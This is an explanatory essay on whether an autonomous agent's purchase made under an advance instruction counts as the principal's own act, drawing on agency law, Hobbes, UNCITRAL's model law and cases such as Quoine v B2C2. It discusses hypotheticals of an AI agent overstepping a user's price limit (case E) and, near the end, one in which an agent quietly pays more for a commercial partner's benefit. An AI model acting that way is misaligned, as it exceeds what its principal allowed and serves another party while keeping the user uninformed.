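# When an Advance Instruction to an Autonomous Agent Counts as the Principal's Own Act

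## The question and the terms it needs

An advance instruction is an order for someone or something else to carry out later if a certain event occurs. A traveller gives one when she says, "Buy one return ticket to Lisbon for June if the fare falls below €300." Weeks may pass before the fare falls, and she will probably be busy with something else when it does. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about when the resulting purchase is her own act, as if she had pressed the button herself, rather than only something that happened on her account.

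Even before computers, investors left orders with their brokers to sell if a share reached a certain price, and software has made such arrangements ordinary. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) describes purchases in which the user delegates days or weeks ahead, the agent buys once the price reaches a set level, and the user never sees the checkout page. When a shopper clicks a button herself, a court can at least start from the click to work out what she agreed to. With an agent in between, Patel writes, assent "gets harder to locate", because it may lie in the original instruction, the user's settings, the agent's automated click or the payment. Patel thinks courts need to know when an earlier delegation and an agent's later conduct together amount to agreement, and can leave aside whether machines have minds.

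### Five purchases

The ticket instruction is clear when the traveller gives it, but later events create different kinds of problems.

- Case A: The fare falls to €280 in an ordinary sale, and the agent buys.
- Case B: The fare falls to €280 because a strike makes it likely that the airline will cancel the flight. The agent buys.
- Case C: The traveller has dropped the trip and told nobody, the agent included. The fare falls to €280, and the agent buys.
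- Case D: The airline's system offers the ticket at €3 by mistake, and the agent buys.
- Case E: The fare never falls below €310. The agent pays €310, judging that this is what the traveller wants.

In cases A to D the agent follows the wording of the traveller's instruction. In B and D the price is low for a reason she presumably never considered. In C the market behaved just as she expected, but she had changed. The agent departs from the wording only in E, perhaps to her benefit, since someone willing to pay €299 may well prefer paying €310 to staying at home.

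The traveller is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that gives the instruction and for whom the agent acts. The agent is whoever or whatever carries the instruction out. She has given a standing instruction, which stays in force until it expires or she withdraws it, so the agent in case C is still looking at fares. It is also a conditional instruction, because the agent is to act only if a stated condition holds. An instruction can be standing without being conditional, as in "Feed the cat every morning while I am away". The reverse is also possible. "If the early train is full, take the next one", said at the ticket window, has a condition but lasts only a minute.

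The trigger is the event that meets the condition and sets the agent acting, in this example the drop below €300. Prices are a typical source of triggers, and the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), uses market prices as an example of the changing information that can set off an automated step in making a contract. The trigger is an actual event with its own causes and consequences, while the condition is a description, and the traveller's description includes nothing about the market except the price. The strike in case B is therefore part of the trigger but not part of the condition. Much of the dispute over advance instructions is about who should bear the risk of what the description left out.

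### Two meanings of "agent"

Lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by "agent". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of his own. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this with a definition from computing, in which an AI agent is an artificial entity that acts on its surroundings in accordance with an objective function, a formal statement of its goal. It takes in information, acts, observes the result, and acts again. No one has to consent for this loop to run. Riedl and Desai also note that computer scientists usually model two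 parties, the agent and the person who programs or uses it. Agency law has always dealt with a third as well, the outsider who does business with the agent and needs to know whom the deal binds, such as the airline in the Lisbon cases.

The difference affects who pays when an agent overspends. Riedl and Desai imagine a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on sending a document and spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond his authority, he owes the $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant in case E might have to pay the amount above the traveller's limit himself, but software has no money to pay with. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense at all, because it cannot make agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. The paper concludes that the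 only plausible candidate is the company that provides the system.

The same paper has an example close to the Lisbon ticket, in which a user tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300. She is at best the outsider in that transaction, because the software acts for the airline, even if it is useful to her. In the five Lisbon cases, the agent acts for the traveller. That agent may be a legal agent, meaning a person in the sense of agency law, or an AI agent, meaning software, and some of the disagreements below depend on which it is.

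### Three questions in one

People use the question "Is it my act?" to ask about attribution, liability and moral responsibility. Attribution is the finding that an act counts as a given person's act. Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of an act, whether or not the act counts as the payer's own. A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it.

*Bird v DP (a pseudonym)*, decided by the High Court of Australia in 2024, shows why lawyers need the distinction. In 1971 a Catholic priest in Port Fairy, Australia, sexually abused a five-year-old boy while visiting the boy's parents. The victim sued the diocese in 2020, and two courts held it vicariously liable, although the priest was not its employee and neither court found that he had acted as its agent. The High Court reversed that result, and five of the judges distinguished between ideas that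 had all been called "vicarious liability". When an agent acts with the principal's authorisation, or the principal accepts the act afterwards, the act becomes the principal's own, and she is liable for it as she would be for anything else she did. When an employee commits a wrong in the course of the job, the act remains the employee's, but the employer is liable for it "despite the defendant being free of fault".

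The diocese was not liable on either ground, because it had never authorised the abuse and had never employed the priest. A separate claim that the diocese had itself been negligent, which did depend on fault, had already failed at trial. Courts in other countries might have decided the case differently. Giliker (2025), in *Caging the Bird*, describes a "radical split" over vicarious liability between Australia and common law systems such as those of England and Wales and Canada. That split concerns how far liability should reach, so one can accept the difference between treating an act as someone's own and making them pay for it without accepting the Australian view of who should pay.

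UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national legislation, keeps attribution separate from liability and state of mind. Its guide treats attribution as identifying the person "behind" a system's output, and leaves the other two matters to other rules. The guide adds that attribution is ordinarily a step towards liability, which is probably why people confuse the two.

Case B shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that the agent is a professional travel agent who had read about the strike and bought the ticket without telling the traveller. The purchase is plausibly the traveller's own act, since she asked for a ticket below €300 and someone acting for her bought one. But she may not have to bear the loss if the flight never leaves and the fare is not refundable. Under the Restatement, a legal agent owes the principal reasonable care and must keep her informed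 of relevant facts, so an agent who kept quiet about the strike may have to compensate her. The travel agent is also the natural person to blame, having known about the strike, while the traveller did nothing wrong by not following labour disputes at the airline.

If an AI agent takes the travel agent's place, the ticket may still be the traveller's, for the same reason as before. But she cannot sue the software, and she probably cannot sensibly blame it. She bears the loss unless she can recover it from the airline or the company that supplied the software. If that company took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame.

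### Author and actor

The old idea behind attribution is a maxim of agency law, *qui facit per alium facit per se* (whoever acts through another does the act himself). In a fuller and more guarded version, he who acts through another acts *as if* he were doing it himself. On the short version, the traveller really does buy a ticket when her agent buys one, whereas on the longer version other people merely treat her as though she had. The difference matters philosophically, though it may not matter to a court enforcing the contract for the ticket. Lawyers have also quoted the maxim to explain why employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, which helped produce the confusion that the Australian judges were trying to clear up.

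Thomas Hobbes developed the idea into a theory in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He compares a deputy or an attorney to a stage actor, because each speaks in the person of somebody else. Where the represented person "owns" the words and actions, that person is the author, and the one who performs them is the actor. Just as an owner has dominion over goods, an author has a right to do an action, which Hobbes calls authority. An actor who makes a covenant by authority therefore binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself".

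On Hobbes's account, however, the author is not obliged by a covenant that the actor makes "against or beside the authority he gave". An outsider who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk, and where the authority is feigned the covenant obliges only the actor, "there being no author but himself". If the agent in case E were a human assistant who told the airline that he had permission to pay €310, the traveller would not be bound, because she authorised only a purchase below €300. The assistant would be bound, and would in effect have bought the ticket on his own account. Modern courts protect the outsider more than Hobbes did. The Australian judges count apparent authorisation alongside the express and implied kinds, so a principal who leads an airline to believe that her agent has unlimited authority may be bound by what he does.

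In Hobbes's theory, the author who owns an act sometimes takes the blame for it in place of the actor who performed it, but not always. If an actor has covenanted to obey and the author commands him to do something against the law of nature, the author breaks that law, not the actor. Later in *Leviathan*, however, Hobbes counts both as criminals when the act breaks the civil law and injures a third person.

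Hobbes also mentions authors who own an action "conditionally". These are sureties, people who undertake to do a thing themselves if somebody else has not done it by a certain time. The traveller is an author of the simple kind, even though she has put a condition on what her actor may do.

Hobbes's account is harder to apply to an AI agent. He allows that a rector or an overseer can represent a church or a bridge, but he insists that inanimate things cannot be authors. His solution to case E was to make the actor the author of whatever he did without authority, which fails if the actor is a program, because a program cannot be an author. The traveller did not authorise the purchase at €310, so either some other person is its author, perhaps the company that provides the program, or it has no author and the airline's contract has no other party.

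### Five positions

There are five main positions on when the agent's later act is the principal's own. The first, embodied in UNCITRAL's model law, is that the act is the principal's because the system is a tool with no will of its own. Agency lawyers hold that the act is hers only if it falls within the authority she gave. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wishes, given what she has said or done. A third position, from the philosophy of action, is that the act is hers when it carries out her conditional intention, which is an intention to do something if a condition holds. Theorists of liability argue that the principal should answer for the act even if it is not her own. Finally, some lawyers and philosophers maintain that certain acts need a fresh human decision at the time, however clear the earlier instruction was.

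## The act is the user's because the system is a tool

On the tool view, software is an instrument like a hammer or a vending machine, with no will of its own, so whatever it does when the traveller uses it to buy the Lisbon ticket is her act, whether or not she foresaw the result. A human assistant does have a will of his own. He may misread her instruction or decide to ignore it, so the law needs a rule for purchases that he meant to make but she did not want.

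The best argument for this view is practical. People automate their purchases so they do not have to know about each one beforehand. If the traveller could disown every purchase she had not foreseen, she could keep the bargains and reject the rest, and the airline, which never sees her instruction, would not know whether it had sold a seat. She chose the program and set its price limit, and she gets the flight. The view also fills the gap that a program leaves in Hobbes's theory, because there is always a user to whom the act can be attributed.

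### Earlier law

Judges were already applying this reasoning to computers in the 1970s. In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), a driver let his car insurance lapse, had an accident, and then paid the premium. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy and backdated it to before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer, but a US federal appeals court held the company to the policy. The court reasoned that a computer works only on the information and directions people give it, so the error was State Farm's.

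The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, makes this idea a general rule. Under section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. According to the drafters' official comment, the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine, so it can exist even if nobody had that particular contract in mind. The traveller's intention would then be the one she had when she gave the instruction, however long ago that was.

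In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after booking. Another page of the website said that they could not. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument (California barred a similar defence by statute in 2025). It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The case is good authority for treating the chatbot's words as the airline's. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate,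 so the case offers little guidance on a user who took every care.

### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest that a system has a will. The law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including systems whose output nobody can predict exactly. Under articles 5 and 6, a court may not refuse to recognise a purchase merely because no person reviewed it or because it depended on changing information such as a fare.

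Article 7 settles whose purchase it was. Its first paragraph defers to any procedure that the parties have agreed on, perhaps in a framework contract or in the rules of an online platform that both have joined. If they have agreed on nothing, the second paragraph attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, this should be the person with the strongest link to the action, and a court might consider:

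- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who benefited from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- the customs of the trade and the parties' own established practices.

On most of these counts, the traveller is the user. The company that runs the software has more control over how it works than she does, and may earn a fee, but she deployed the agent, set the €300 limit and gets the ticket. She need not have known about the individual steps, and the court need not find out what she was thinking. If she went to a human travel agent who runs the software, he might be the user under article 7, and whether he had bought the ticket for her would then depend on ordinary agency law. Any claim she has against the software company also falls under other law.

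Under the third paragraph of article 7, an unexpected outcome alone does not let a user escape attribution. The fourth paragraph keeps attribution separate from liability.

In contract law, the outcome sometimes depends on what a party intended or knew. In 2023 the working group discussed a principle for determining this when a system had acted alone. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances in which she put it into operation. UNCITRAL eventually left the principle out, mainly because national laws treat intention and knowledge in so many different ways. Judges will therefore have to decide the question case by case.

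Article 8 offers some protection to people whose systems surprise them. It is optional, and the official text prints it in square brackets, because there were doubts about whether a special rule was necessary and fears that it might interfere with domestic contract law. The starting point is that a party who uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Under article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions both hold:

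- The party whose action it was could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or ought to have known, that she did not expect it.

The first condition concerns what the party could reasonably have expected at the time of the action, not what she actually expected. One suggestion during the drafting was that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had she known about the action from the outset.

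Where article 8 applies, the purchase is still attributed to the user, but the other side may not hold her to it. Her surprise alone is not enough for the article to apply. In case E, the traveller may be surprised to find that she has paid €310, but the airline can hold her to the price because it had no way of knowing about her limit.

### Adoption and contract terms

No state enacted the model law in 2025. UNCITRAL (2026) records enactments that year only of older model laws, on electronic commerce, electronic transferable records and cross-border insolvency. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade, also from 2025, covers automated contracting and incorporates UNCITRAL's texts on electronic commerce (Cambridge International Law Journal), but it too is only a template for legislation.

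In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) wrote in May 2026 that legislation still seemed some way off. They are drafting terms that companies can put into their contracts in the meantime, as part of a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, an association that prepares model rules for Europe. The draft, which the institute has not yet approved, covers only dealings between businesses, so we will suppose that the traveller's employer is buying the Lisbon ticket under a framework contract with the airline.

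Like article 7, the basic term makes the party who uses an agreed system bear the legal effects of what it does. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer four ways of dealing with "unexpected outcomes". In the simplest, such outcomes do not bind the user. Another lets the user object promptly to an action it could not reasonably have expected, and the parties then review the matter together. The other two release a user who gives prompt notice, but one also lets the user keep the deal, and the other expressly binds a user who stays silent.

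Much depends on the definition of "unexpected", and the draft offers three. An outcome may be unexpected because it falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract, because the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set. If the parties choose the user's own settings as the test, the €310 purchase in case E is unexpected because it exceeds the €300 limit. The employer could then get out of the contract even though the airline did not know about the limit, which is much more generous to the employer than article 8. The strike ticket in case B is not unexpected on this test, because the agent kept to its settings. The model law permits these results because it puts the parties' agreement first.

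### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The position faced its hardest court test in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. Quoine's program placed orders based on prices from other exchanges and did about 98% of the market-making. B2C2, an English company, was another market-maker. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its software.

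Boonen's program based its prices on the 20 best orders in the exchange's order book, the list of open offers. He realised that the book might some day have too few orders to calculate a price from, so he gave the program a fallback price for selling ether. He first set it very high, then cut it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally to 10. By April 2017 the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

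On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program accordingly. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders, and the order book thinned out over the next six days. This affected how the exchange valued its customers' holdings. On 19 April its software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine as possibly unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which by then was Boonen's fallback. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. They did not have the 3,093 bitcoin, so their accounts went negative.

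When Quoine noticed the trades the next day, it reversed them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, pointing out that the exchange's own terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine's main defence was that the trades were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price.

Four of the five judges rejected that defence. They first had to explain how contracts could exist when nobody on either side had known that the trades would happen or at what price. They drew on an English case about a car park, in which the owner of a ticket machine made an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In another English case, software had issued policies that bound an insurer before the insurer knew about them. In the majority's view, a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. The traders had chosen to deal this way and had not bargained for a chance to review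 the results. They were content to abide by what the programs did, at least within their programmed limits.

The next issue was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, may also help the mistaken party if the other ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But B2C2 did not know about the trades until they were over, so it was hard to see how it could have known that they were a mistake. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, commenting on the trial judgment, objected that on this reasoning anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from the doctrine.

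The majority asked whether the programmer, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Anything he learned between then and the making of the contract would also count, so a programmer who discovers a fault cannot leave the program running to exploit it.

The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, that he thought a trade at that price unlikely, and that he never considered customers whose positions the exchange might close automatically. The majority saw no reason to disturb these findings. They also thought that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake. Both programs had produced the price they were built to produce, and the customers had wrongly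 assumed only that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of the contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but thought that equity should allow Quoine to undo the trades. He objected that the majority's test would require Boonen to have foreseen these particular trades, or to have believed that every possible trade at his fallback price would be a mistake. Mance would instead ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. In his view, such a trader would obviously have seen that something had gone wrong, as Boonen evidently did when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email no weight because it showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. For Mance, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not accept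 the risk of every gross malfunction. Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else, so he considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money.

Mance's test works better for events that no programmer imagined, which are the most likely to produce absurd trades. But under it, a trader can never be quite sure that very profitable trades will stand. Mance still treated the trades as contracts between B2C2 and the customers, though he would have made them voidable, meaning valid until someone entitled to do so sets them aside. So all five judges were willing to treat the programs' actions as binding the people behind them, at least initially.

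### Being bound and having willed it

The majority relied on B2C2's software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. This let them work backwards from the price to what Boonen had in mind when he chose it. *Bockhorst* depends on a similar view of computers. But an AI agent may respond differently to the same fare on different days, and perhaps nobody at the company that built it considered what it should do about an airline strike. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for cases where a computer might have "a mind of its own", and the drafters of the American statute had already remarked in 1999 that courts might have to take account of programs that learn.

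The judges in *Quoine* did not have to choose between the programmer's knowledge and the user's, because the programmer was a director of the company that used the program. The traveller has probably never met the people who wrote her program. The majority mentioned the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so a court could perhaps look at what the traveller knew when she set her limit.

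UNCITRAL's model law avoids these difficulties because it covers both deterministic and unpredictable systems, and attribution under it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. But attribution that ignores state of mind cannot show that the traveller willed the purchase. If a program has no will, the purchase is not the program's act, but that does not make it the traveller's. A branch that falls on a neighbour's car has no will either, and nobody would call the damage the tree owner's act, even if the owner has to pay for it.

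Defenders of the tool view therefore need a further reason why using something makes its results one's own. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide suggest that this reason has more to do with risk than with will. Someone's benefit from a contract, or the custom of the trade, can be a good reason to hold her to it, but neither is evidence of what she willed. The European draft terms also support this reading, since two companies can decide by agreement which of them will bear the effects of a surprising purchase, but not whether one of them willed it.

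The usual reply is that private will has never mattered much in contract law. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound, because courts go by what her conduct would reasonably mean to the other side. The tool view only has to establish who is bound, and the rules on mistake can deal with outcomes nobody wanted. UNCITRAL's guide takes the same approach, which works reasonably well for pricing errors.

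It works less well when the user is mistaken about something other than the terms. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), which the majority in *Quoine* discussed at length, a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking that they were old. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he believed the contract itself promised old oats. It was not enough for the farmer to know that he thought the oats were old. The traveller who gets a ticket for a flight likely to be cancelled is in much the same position. A traveller who has changed her mind has made no mistake about the contract. In such cases the rules on mistake leave the loss with the user. A defender can accept that, but then calling the purchase "her own act" means little more than that she made it possible and bears the risk.

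### The five tickets

On the tool view, all five purchases are the traveller's own if an AI agent makes them. Case A is straightforward. In case B she has a ticket for a flight that may never leave, and even article 8 would probably not help her, because she should have expected her agent to make a purchase below €300. In case C she has to keep a ticket for a trip she has dropped, because the airline and the software had no indication that she had changed her mind.

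Case D is the only purchase with a good chance of being undone, and the airline would be the party seeking to undo it. The €3 purchase is as much the traveller's act as any other, but the price is a term of the contract and the airline's system got the price wrong. On the majority's test in *Quoine*, the airline would probably lose, because the traveller set an upper limit without thinking about errors and many fares below €300 are genuine. On Mance's test, it would probably win, because anyone who saw a return fare of €3 would suspect a mistake, unless the airline was known for such promotions. The outcome under Article 8 would depend on whether a court thinks that a buyer who was not looking ought to have known what she would have seen if she had looked.

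The verdict on case E is the hardest to accept: the purchase is the traveller's even though it exceeded her limit, though she may have a claim against the company that supplied the software. *Quoine* supports this result less than it seems to, because the majority spoke of programs that stay within their programmed limits. A human assistant who exceeded the traveller's limit would have gone beyond his actual authority, but article 7 sets no such limit on what a tool can do in its user's name.

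## The act is the principal's only within the authority given

In agency law, an act done on someone's behalf counts as theirs only if the person who did it had authority to do it. If a human assistant pays €310 for the Lisbon ticket, more than the traveller allowed, an agency lawyer would take that as a reason to deny that the purchase is her act.

Actual authority depends on what the principal has conveyed to the agent, while apparent authority depends on what she has led an outsider to believe. Only actual authority closely reflects her wishes, so it is the better guide to whether the agent's act was her own.

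### Actual authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the basic test in section 2.01. An agent acts with actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way. His belief must also accord with the principal's "manifestations" to him, meaning what she has expressed by words or conduct.

The test applies when the agent buys the ticket, which may be weeks after the traveller gave the instruction. Even a detailed instruction leaves the agent something to decide then. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The document has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would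 have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority to do so, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no limit on the cost. The manager may well have preferred a cheaper service, but the assistant had authority if he actually and reasonably believed that FedEx was acceptable to the manager. If he had privately expected the manager to object, he would have lacked authority, even if an assistant who expected no objection could have had authority to make the same choice.

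Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an online teaching text, reproduces section 2.02, which gives an agent actual authority to do what the principal has asked for, expressly or by implication, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. For example, a driver she sends across the country with a package may buy petrol at her expense. If the agent knows what she meant by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the circumstances he has notice of and his duty to put her interests first.

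In one of the casebook's exercises, Paul asks Adam to buy first editions of some gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, who slips a clause into the contract that sends any claim over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause, because nobody would take a request to buy books as permission to give up the right to a trial over something else. By the same reasoning, the traveller's agent may accept the airline's ordinary baggage rules, but not a waiver of her claim over last year's lost suitcase.

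### Horses, cobras and a late letter

These rules reflect a view of the agent as an extension of the principal, which DeMott (2015), the Restatement's former reporter (chief drafter), sets out in *Defining agency and its scope*. Some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, are substitutes who decide for themselves what is best for the person they serve. When an agent decides how to act, he should instead interpret his instructions as he reasonably understands the principal would then wish. If new circumstances would have led her to act differently, he should do so too, even if he thinks her choice unwise.

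Suppose a principal tells her agent, "Buy no more horses," and then one of her horses dies. Taken literally, the instruction forbids a replacement, but she gave it while the horse was alive. If the agent knows she gave it only because the stables were full, he can reasonably believe she would now want the empty stall filled. If she gave it because she was short of money or tired of horses, the instruction still applies. If he doesn't know why she gave it, he has little reason to think she wants another horse and should ask her.

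Suppose instead that she gives the agent $100,000 to spend on the menagerie "as you see fit", and he spends it on cobras. Under the Restatement, a principal who grants wide discretion must accept the result, even if she regrets it, as long as the agent acted reasonably. Whether buying cobras is reasonable depends on what he knows about her and the menagerie. The purchase probably counts as her own act if the menagerie already has a reptile house, but probably not if she has told him that snakes terrify her, because "as you see fit" does not entitle him to ignore what he knows.

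Authority can also come too late, as when the letter granting it reaches the agent after he has acted. The principal wanted the act done, but the agent had no actual authority because nothing that had reached him gave him grounds for thinking the principal wanted it. An unspoken change of mind, like the traveller's in case C, likewise does not end authority.

DeMott also writes that a principal's consent, once she has expressed it, continues to "lurk" in the background and can bind her to a later transaction that she would by then prefer to avoid. This is consistent with the idea that the agent should follow her present wishes if the wishes that count are those he has reason to attribute to her when he acts. Her wishes when she gave the instruction are evidence of what she wants now, and often the best evidence he has, but other evidence can outweigh them.

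### When circumstances end the authority

Section 3.09 applies this idea to how authority ends. An agent's actual authority ends as he and the principal have agreed, or when circumstances arise from which he "should reasonably conclude" that she would no longer assent. The word "should" means he cannot keep his authority by overlooking what is obvious. If the traveller was going to Lisbon for a conference and her assistant opens an email saying it has been cancelled, his authority to buy the ticket ends, even though she has not withdrawn the instruction. If the organisers write only to her, his authority continues until she tells him or he has other reason to realise she is no longer going.

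The strike in case B is slightly different, because the traveller presumably still wants to go to Lisbon. A travel agent who knows about the strike has reason to think she would not want this particular ticket, but no reason to think she would refuse a cheap fare once the strike is over. So it is more natural to say that the instruction stays in force but does not cover this purchase. Sections 2.01 and 2.02 deal with what an instruction covers.

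It is hard to decide how strong the agent's reasons have to be. Some travellers would risk €280 on a flight that might be cancelled, especially if they expected a refund. If agents could refuse clear instructions because of a theory about what their principals really wanted, principals would lose much of the benefit of giving instructions. The Restatement's test partly addresses this worry because it depends on what the principal would wish, not what would be good for her. A quick message to the traveller would often settle the question, though the fare might disappear before she replied.

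### Binding the principal anyway

An airline that sells a ticket through a traveller's assistant usually does not know what instructions the traveller gave. Desai and Riedl argue that if the traveller could always escape a purchase by pointing to those instructions, outsiders would stop dealing with agents. Section 2.03 therefore gives an agent apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief can be traced to something the principal has said or done.

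An agent cannot create apparent authority by his own assurances alone. If the assistant tells the airline that he may pay €310, that does not give him apparent authority. He probably does have it if the traveller has registered him with the airline as the person who books her flights and has not mentioned a limit. Apparent authority can outlast actual authority, because it ends only when the airline can no longer reasonably believe that he is still authorised. Even without apparent authority, the traveller may be liable if she carelessly let the airline believe that he was acting for her and it relied on that belief to its detriment.

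When none of these rules applies, the airline can recover its loss from an assistant who lacked authority. Riedl and Desai note that the law treats an agent as guaranteeing that he has the authority he acts on. Hobbes reached a similar result by making the actor the author of the covenant, but the modern assistant pays compensation rather than becoming the buyer.

Apparent authority can bind the traveller to a ticket that she had expressly forbidden her assistant to buy. It is doubtful whether this makes the purchase her own act in any sense beyond the legal one. Her own act was to give the airline a misleading impression, which is a good reason for her to bear the consequences. But it would be strange to say that she bought the ticket through him when he knew that she did not want it.

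Ratification is a better candidate, because it depends on the principal's own decision, though one made after the act. Under the Restatement, a principal can accept an act done on her behalf without authority, either by saying so or by conduct that implies it. The law then generally treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. If the traveller learns that her assistant paid €310 and takes the flight anyway, she has almost certainly ratified the purchase. She has to accept it as a whole, so she cannot keep the ticket and insist on paying €300.

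Ratification does not bind a principal unless she knows the material facts. In case B, if the traveller thanks her agent for the €280 ticket without knowing about the strike, she can still refuse it. Once she knows, she cannot wait indefinitely to see how things turn out. The Restatement does not allow her to ratify after circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the airline to the sale. Without that rule, she could gamble at the airline's expense, taking the ticket if the strike ended and fares rose, and disowning it if the flight never left.

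### Can software have authority?

All of this assumes an agent who has beliefs and owes duties. The Restatement's drafters did not think a computer program qualified. In a comment quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), they wrote that a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". They described programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, which is the tool view, but they limited this with the words "at present".

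Dalton Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020) traces the comment to the Restatement's definition of a person. Powell explains that a person, for this purpose, is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A company qualifies but a dog does not, and the drafters grouped programs with animals and inanimate objects.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists two arguments that principals typically use to escape liability for an agent's actions: that there was no agency relationship, or that the agent exceeded his authority. A traveller whose software pays €310 can make the first argument, but it does not help her, because if the program was only her instrument, she bought the ticket herself. She cannot make the second, because an instrument has no authority to exceed. She therefore loses the protection she had against an overspending human assistant, even though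 the software does the same job and makes the same mistake.

Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether to close this gap. Kolt cites John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that when someone uses a computer as she would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Anthony Bellia objected that if bots had actual authority, their relationship with their users would be unrecognisable as agency. Simon Chesterman objects on practical grounds that agency law stops being useful just when a system goes beyond its user's control, because the principal is not liable for unauthorised acts and the law presumes that the agent can answer for them. If the traveller is not bound by the €310 purchase and the software cannot pay, the airline may have nobody to claim from.

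Powell responds that agency law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed rules in predictable settings, not systems that cope with events nobody anticipated. He may be right about the drafters, but coping with the unexpected does not enable a system to own property or pay damages. As a fallback, he suggests putting the system in control of a limited liability company with no human members, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Shawn Bayern. Such a company could own money and be sued, but it would still be unclear what it would mean for the system to believe something about the traveller's wishes.

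### Loyalty

Loyalty is at least as serious an obstacle. As DeMott explains, someone who owes no duty of loyalty to anyone is not an agent under American law. *Agents Aren't Agents* contends that an AI agent would be unfit for the role even if a legislature made it a person, because too many people give it orders. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds further instructions, and the user's request comes last. The paper also warns against solving this by giving the system undivided loyalty to its user, because it might then carry out illegal or harmful orders.

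That warning is weaker than it seems, because a human agent can also refuse an illegal act, such as fraud, without being disloyal. Commercial conflicts of interest matter more to the traveller. Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks for an item costing less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached his duty of loyalty.

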